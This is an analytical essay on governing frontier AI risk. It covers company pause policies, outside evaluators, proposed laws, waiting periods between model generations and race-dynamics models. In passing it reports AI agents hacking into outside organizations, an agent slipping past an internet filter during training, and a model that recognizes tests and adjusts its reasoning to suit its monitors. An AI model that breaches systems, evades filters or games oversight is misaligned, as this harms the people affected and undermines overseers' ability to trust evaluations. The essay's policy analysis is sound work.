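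Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these rules if-then commitments. He admits companies' early versions were often vague and came with little justification. But he thinks a full understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, so a company should publish a rough rule, notice its faults and keep improving it, much as it does with its products. This approach applies trial and error to the rule instead of the technology, and it works if small incidents reveal the rule's faults before they matter in a large one.

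### Rules that companies set for themselves

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

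Anthropic's new policy on pausing depends partly on its rivals, whereas its old promise depended only on its own models and safeguards. The case for the change is Scott Alexander's point that a careful company may do harm by stopping alone. But the change makes Anthropic least likely to pause in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to take risks.

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels for hacking, High and Critical. Roughly, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level, and two days later began releasing it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would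 have access to its full hacking abilities.

OpenAI's conditional rule allows it to release a dangerous model with adequate safeguards, so releasing Astra did not break the rule. The problem is that OpenAI also decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026.

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
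| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises | Its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other tool use with its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter during training | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
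| Anthropic, November | The start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

The details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

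In each case the company itself chose to stop and decided when to start again. The first three pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are examples of trial and error, which worked because the damage was small.

Anthropic's November delay is closer to a preemptive measure. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others will follow.

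Outsiders have little way to confirm any of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because its October filing for a stock market listing also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

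### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could check such a claim. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Such an evaluator could see when a training run starts, or whether researchers are using a model they have promised not to use.

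Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI followed. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, because real employee access would expose trade secrets. That worry is reasonable, but bank supervisors also handle secrets, under laws that punish them for leaks. Because the access is voluntary, a company can also end it once evaluators find something embarrassing.

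The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, also calls for outside auditors. The White House later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor who visits once a year can check a company's records but sees much less of its daily work.

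### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

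In the United States, the states have acted first. The lawyer Jonathan Tam summarizes their laws in *United States*. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the conditional rules become public, but each company still writes most of its own.

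California may go further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November under which the state would set the safety standards itself. Companies would have to let independent testers check models throughout training, development and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

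### Four bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June, set up voluntary vetting of advanced models (Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*) and ruled out mandatory licensing before release (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Four bills would replace or add to this arrangement.

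| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Before a company uses or releases a model; most duties start after 18 months, emergency orders almost at once |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Before release |
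| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Commerce Department | In an emergency; the July version also had yearly audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No new tests; companies report incidents | Homeland Security Department | After an incident; rules due 90 days after the bill becomes law |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the four to strong precaution, because a developer needs permission before release. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's work only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government would then have to justify stopping the work, possibly with poor evidence and little time.

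The July version also placed heavier duties on larger developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish certain information and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The revised version keeps stronger state laws in place, some of which the original would have overridden.

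The Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Their owners would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep a working way to shut the systems down. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and disobeying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

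But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a large gap in the bill, which applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which helped prompt the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

A rule that begins at public release misses the period when a company is already using a new model internally, and a model that can hack or escape is dangerous then too. The SAFE AI Act would better address this period by having government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve, and require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated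 AI research.

Any of these bills would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. It would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and kill switches could attract enough Republicans for an override. If so, measures for responding to incidents may pass before measures for preventing them.

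### A wait between generations

AI that helps build its own successor could leave less and less time for testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore includes a speed limit among five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

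Anthropic has started with a 14-day waiting period. During that time, it will not use a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, but it may use the model for safety and security work.

The following illustration shows what a wait would do. Suppose the first generation of models takes 90 days to build, and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before because better models speed up the work. The two-thirds is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure or whether it would stay constant. Ten generations would then take

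90 × (1 − (2/3)¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 2/3) ≈ 265 days

There are nine points at which a new model starts helping to build the next, so a wait applies nine times.

| Wait each time | Time for ten generations | Time between the last two models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 days | 2 days |
| 14 days | 391 days | 16 days |
| 60 days | 805 days | 62 days |
| 90 days | 1,075 days | 92 days |

Without a wait, the tenth model arrives about two days after the ninth, and infinitely many generations would fit within 270 days. A waiting period sets a minimum time for each generation, however good the models become, so a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year.

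Waiting periods add proportionally more to development time if progress speeds up. If every generation took 90 days, ten would take 900 days, and nine 14-day waits would add 14%. In the accelerating case, the same waits add almost half to the total time. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so some acceleration is already happening. But two weeks between models is very little time to find a hidden fault, fix it and check the repair.

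In the illustration, all work on the next model stops during each wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, so the rule would slow them less. A company could also wait less often by taking fewer, larger steps, which would be less safe. Somebody also has to decide which research counts as safety work. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful.

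Competition limits how long anyone can wait. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American law would apply equally to every American company, but in this illustration nine waits of 60 days, about 18 months in total, would use up the lead over China before the tenth generation unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the lead, and better protection against theft.

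A fixed waiting period can also be too long, if evaluators finish early and find nothing, or too short, if they find something alarming just before it ends. Letting an agency extend the wait solves the second problem, provided the agency has the staff to judge the results.

### Models that recognize a test

A rule that ties permission to test results depends on those tests, and models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, an earlier model behaved badly in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Astra began to recognize when it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study. Its lower rate of bad behavior could therefore reflect a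 real improvement, or partly a better ability to spot tests.

In Kaivanto's terms, this lowers the quality of the tests, because a dangerous model and a safe one get more similar scores. A regulator should therefore rely less on a good result and require safeguards at a lower level of suspicion. Some companies already do this. In August, before confirming the result, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls.

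The chance of missing a dangerous model also grows over many generations. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models. If ten successive models are dangerous, the chance that it catches all ten is only about 35%. Adding an equally good test that fails independently of the first would raise this to about 90%. But if a model can recognize both tests, they will fail together, and the second adds much less. So besides more tests of the same kind, evaluators need other kinds of evidence, such as records of what a model does in ordinary use and studies of its internal workings. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so for now evaluators can get some evidence by monitoring that reasoning.

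A company can also comply with the rules only on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that any requirement for risk reports could stop a determined company from doing this easily. As evidence, he cites the separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law alongside its own policy. The separate framework doesn't show that Anthropic broke the law, and a company might reasonably commit to less in a legal document than it hopes to do. But it supports his view that independent auditors have to judge the quality of a report, not only check that it exists.

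### Rules that change when they start to matter

The companies can rewrite their own thresholds, even after seeing a model's results, so the thresholds do little to constrain them. Anthropic revised its pause rule before it had publicly stopped training under the old one. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

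Karnofsky replies that companies ought to revise rules they wrote early and with little evidence. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise these rules and whether they settle the questions they left open. That is fair, but the timing and direction of a change matter too. A company might tighten a rule after an incident, or relax one because its tests turned out to be too pessimistic. In both cases it has learned something about the danger, which it has not if it relaxes a rule because a competitor is catching up. It would be easier to tell these cases apart if companies had to give notice before a change takes effect and get an outsider's agreement before applying it to a model they have already built.

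Amodei thinks competition can also improve voluntary rules. He tells new hires who chose Anthropic for a safety practice to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for this. But the practices that spread most easily are the least burdensome. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

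A law would apply the same rule to everybody. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments limit companies only as much as the companies choose, and called for binding government standards (ARI, 2026). Amodei now agrees that voluntary rules are not enough, because even one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

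### Who writes the rules

The companies that know most about frontier AI also have the most to gain from rules that hurt their competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper open models threaten their business. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies keep others out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to shut AI down.

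Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a leaked bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the bill would override some state laws. Hashim (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026) argues that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

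Amodei's proposal of November 30 is much tougher. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training as well as release if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that followed the law could still be sued. A 60-to-90-day wait would also affect Anthropic directly, since Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems.

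A rule isn't wrong just because a company would benefit from it. High thresholds spare most small companies the cost, but a growing company faces a sudden burden when it crosses one. Keeping the company out of the decisions that follow is a better protection against regulatory capture. A regulator should set the standards and choose the evaluators, and a court should be able to review a shutdown order soon after it takes effect. Requiring a judge to approve the order beforehand would protect companies better from abuse, but any delay could be serious if a model is already spreading.

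### Laws that arrive late

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would start 18 months after it became law. OpenAI went from its first model at High to its first at Critical in about seven months, from February to September 2026. In the illustration above, all ten generations would take about half the 18 months if there were no waits between them. Emergency powers can start sooner, and companies can adopt the coming rules early, as Anthropic has with its 14 days, but a new regulator needs time to hire people who understand the systems.

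Fixed thresholds also go out of date. If better methods reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 10²⁵, well below the July FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would have an official adjust its computing threshold every year.

*Adaptive regulation* means rules that regulators plan to revise as they learn. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends it as the default for new technologies, because people know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. Regulators would review their rules at set intervals and check whether earlier decisions had worked. They would also plan for people's reactions, such as developers finding ways around a rule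 or a public backlash against it.

Planned review suits conditional rules because the tests and thresholds are the parts most likely to be wrong. It is harder to use for an existential risk, because the evidence that a rule was too loose might be the catastrophe itself. The paper recommends that regulators specify the extreme outcomes in advance and work through scenarios for them. Regulators can also start with strict rules and relax them as evidence comes in, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. Reviews would have to be frequent, because a regulator that checked its thresholds once a year could have missed OpenAI's entire move from High to Critical.

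## Agreements between rivals who are racing

A national law can slow every company in one country but none abroad. AI companies have the same problem among themselves because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, each can slow only its own work. An agreement could leave all of them better off, but it has to work between rivals who don't trust each other.

### Why both sides race

Suppose two countries are developing a powerful technology. Winning is worth 100, and each country would lose 300 in a catastrophe. Each can be careful or fast. A fast country beats a careful one, and two countries at the same speed have an equal chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if only one is fast and 20% if both are fast.

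If both are careful, each expects 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 300 = 43. The table shows what a country can expect in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 43 | −30 |
| Country is fast | 60 | −20 |

A country does better by being fast whether its rival is careful (it gets 60 instead of 43) or fast (it loses 20 instead of 30). So both race, and each expects to lose 20 when it could have had 43 if both had been careful, even though neither has misjudged the danger. Talking it over doesn't help, because a country that promised to be careful would still gain 17 by breaking its promise if its rival kept to theirs.

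A much worse catastrophe would change the result. If each country stood to lose 600, a country with a careful rival would get 37 by being careful and 30 by being fast. With a fast rival, it would lose 60 by being careful and 80 by being fast. Being careful is the better choice in both cases once the loss is above about 513, so governments that believed the loss would be that large could stop racing without a treaty.

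### What an agreement has to change

At the original loss of 300, a side that cheats on a careful rival gains 17, so an agreement deters cheating only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 17. The penalty has to be above 34 if inspectors would catch half of all cheating, and above 170, which is more than the prize, if they would catch a tenth.

The rival's response may be enough to deter cheating. If the rival discovers the cheating in time to race as well, the cheater gets −20 instead of 60, a loss of 80. A chance of timely detection of about 21% is then enough. The threat is believable because a country with a fast rival loses less by racing than by staying careful. But if the rival discovers the cheating only after the cheater has won, it may have no way left to punish the cheater.

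An agreement could also make winning less valuable. If the winner had to give the loser about 19% of the prize, each country would do better by being careful whatever the other did. But this would be hard to enforce once the winner has the more powerful technology.

### *Racing to the precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's technology avoids catastrophe with probability equal to the winner's s. Each team also has a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

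Take two teams that know each other's skill, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. Overtaking is worth s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will let the leader win only if

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of catastrophe. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. If the teams are equally skilled, none has a lead, so they reduce safety to zero.

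Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win. This suggests that inspections could make things worse if they show rivals how close they are and nothing stops them from acting on it. However, the teams in the model have no way to make an agreement.

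### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that is already under way. Two equally capable countries are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The winner takes a prize V and pays a cost I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both countries lose D. In the winner-takes-all case:

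Leader's expected payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's expected payoff = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country therefore prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 300. Leading is better than following if the prize is above 12.5, but the leader expects a gain only if it is above 87.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. With a prize of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 60, so each would rather deploy first. If D doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 162.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

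This depends on the strong assumptions that the AI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it and that somebody will deploy it. In the earlier game, each country that speeds up adds to the risk, so a large enough catastrophe deters both. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. The suicide region shows that shared risk may fail to stop a race, but it doesn't rule out stopping one by agreement, because it leaves out the option of both countries waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

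A country that thinks its AI is safer has even more reason to hurry. Tan adds a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. If D is 300 and a country believes its AI is five percentage points safer than its rival's, the premium is 15, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. The country would therefore go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Leaders of several AI companies have justified staying at the frontier in roughly this way, and the argument gets stronger the more they fear a catastrophe.

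Tan proposes making developers pay a deposit, forfeited if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. To align developers' interests with society's, the deposit would have to be 2D, which nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still help. Sharing the prize could also work, but in this example the follower would need about 46% of it. Inspections would calm the race while both countries were far from the goal. Near the end, however, a country that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine inspections with sharing.

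### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have sometimes changed these incentives. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut and later phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country could not take over the market by refusing to join. Developing countries got more time to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 paid their extra costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

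Substitutes made the agreement much easier. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Countries also had less reason to cheat than in the game above. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for Americans even if the United States acted alone.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues modeled a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. These figures probably overstate the effect of the Montreal Protocol, since some countries had already restricted CFCs and others might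 have acted without a treaty as the damage grew.

The treaty also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists took about six years to discover the increase, which was soon enough because the ozone layer could still recover. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, but that method can't detect an AI training run.

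### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto, as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons program after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. The treaty gave other countries no reliable way to find out what had happened or to impose a penalty.

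Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would learn commercial and defense secrets without catching cheaters. The objection had some merit, because a small laboratory can hide dangerous work and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks and factories, and an international organization checks the declarations, watches the destruction of weapons and inspects ordinary chemical plants. The inspections have worked much better on declared weapons than on hidden ones. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes in all, and the United States destroyed the last of it in 2023. But after Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, the organization's investigators concluded that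 it went on using chemical weapons. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site, but none has done so.

### What inspectors could count

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one way, because the most capable models need huge numbers of chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Companies leave records when they buy chips and claim them on their taxes, and large data centers need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide.

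*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how such an agreement could work. Inspectors would locate most of the world's AI chips, including every sizable cluster, and check how they were being used. Running existing models (inference) would be legal, but large-scale training would not. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if countries didn't trust the monitoring, they could, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. They would then also lose the income from running existing models.

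Inspectors can't count advances in training methods the way they count chips. A party to the agreement could develop better methods and use them in a hidden data center, and monitoring the declared chips would not reveal it. Software could scan the inputs and outputs of AI systems for signs of forbidden research. But running these systems takes relatively few chips, so the scan would have to cover nearly all chips to give much confidence. It would also have to examine ordinary users' conversations, which raises the problem of surveillance again.

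Rivals could also agree to limit models' capabilities rather than the chips used to train them. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to pass common thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI better. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. The agreement would also require someone, such as embedded evaluators, to measure unreleased models.

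Companies have strong financial reasons to resist such limits. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the commitments run for years, and investors expect faster models in return.

### How much warning a violation would give

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes the same principle for AI, with a limit on development low enough that if one country broke the agreement, others would have time to notice and respond before it built something dangerous. But good inspections can't keep a government in an agreement. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

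The warning period can shrink even if everybody complies. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together, according to Semafor. In its scenario, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that under this plan computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can pass the frozen frontier sooner. If a forbidden training run would take a year with today's chips, a country with four times as many could finish it in three months. Inspectors who needed six months to find the run would catch it in time at the start of the pause but not by the end.

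### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but leave out or restrict operations that training requires. Some could have a single approved model built into the circuits. Making more chips would then no longer help anyone cheat faster, and people could keep using AI during a pause of about ten years.

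The supply chain for advanced chips provides a control point. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers explain that a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors inside them. Moving a single machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian says that China has come closest to building its own supply chain but still needs parts from abroad, and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

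Inspectors would have to find the training chips that already exist and monitor them until the new chips replaced them. The researchers accept that an incomplete count of these chips could undermine the pause, and that companies with approved models could become protected monopolies. They would allow some training chips in internationally supervised research centers, where everyone could see the work.

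Better training methods are a harder problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheater has to hide. Suppose Astra took 100,000 chips five months to train, and a country with 10,000 hidden chips wants to train a model with ten times as much computing. The table shows how long the hidden run would take if better methods gave the same result with less computing.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Starting now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
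|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 years | 42 years | 42 years |
| 1.3 times | 42 years | 11 years | 3 years |
| 3 times | 42 years | 2 months | 6 hours |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because researchers would find it hard to improve their methods without large experiments. But a ten-year pause would depend heavily on which row is closest to the truth, and the researchers themselves say the pause's length would depend on gains in efficiency. If methods kept improving quickly, the agreement would also have to restrict research, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

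The three researchers also argue that countries would be playing a repeated game, in which a cheater may gain less at first than it loses when the agreement collapses. In the game above, a cheater gains 17 now, but each later round of racing leaves it 63 worse off than cooperation would. This is a good argument if there are later rounds, but if the first country to cheat could gain permanent control, as Tan assumes, it would have no reason to care about later losses.

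### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calling it the AI Dialogue.

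The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by runaway AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. But two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

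Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they would also create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). But he opposed global rules on AI at the same summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

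None of these announcements limits training or provides for inspections. They could still lead to something stronger, and the think tank IFP recommends that American officials use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. But before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but American restrictions on chip exports were still in dispute (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

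### Would a slowdown give away the lead?

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States has to stay ahead of China (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. His objection is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against a pause that both countries can check, since neither would then be catching up.

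The Chinese have their own reasons for suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June within days of reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Verification also matters because it lets each side judge the other's actions without having to judge its motives. Holliday and Fithian assume only that each government wants a pause if it can confirm that the other is pausing.

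Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei would start with the agreement he thinks is most realistic, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. But the ban on dangerous uses would do little about a race to build more capable models, and less than the other two agreements would.

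Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would have to decide where to stop. Freezing each country at its current level would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse. *AI breakout time* also considers letting those behind catch up to the leader and go no further, but that would remove the lead Trump wants to keep. Rivals have accepted unequal terms before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In return, the United States gave up missiles in Europe that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. The treaty, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites, lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

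## Protective technology and the capacity to recover

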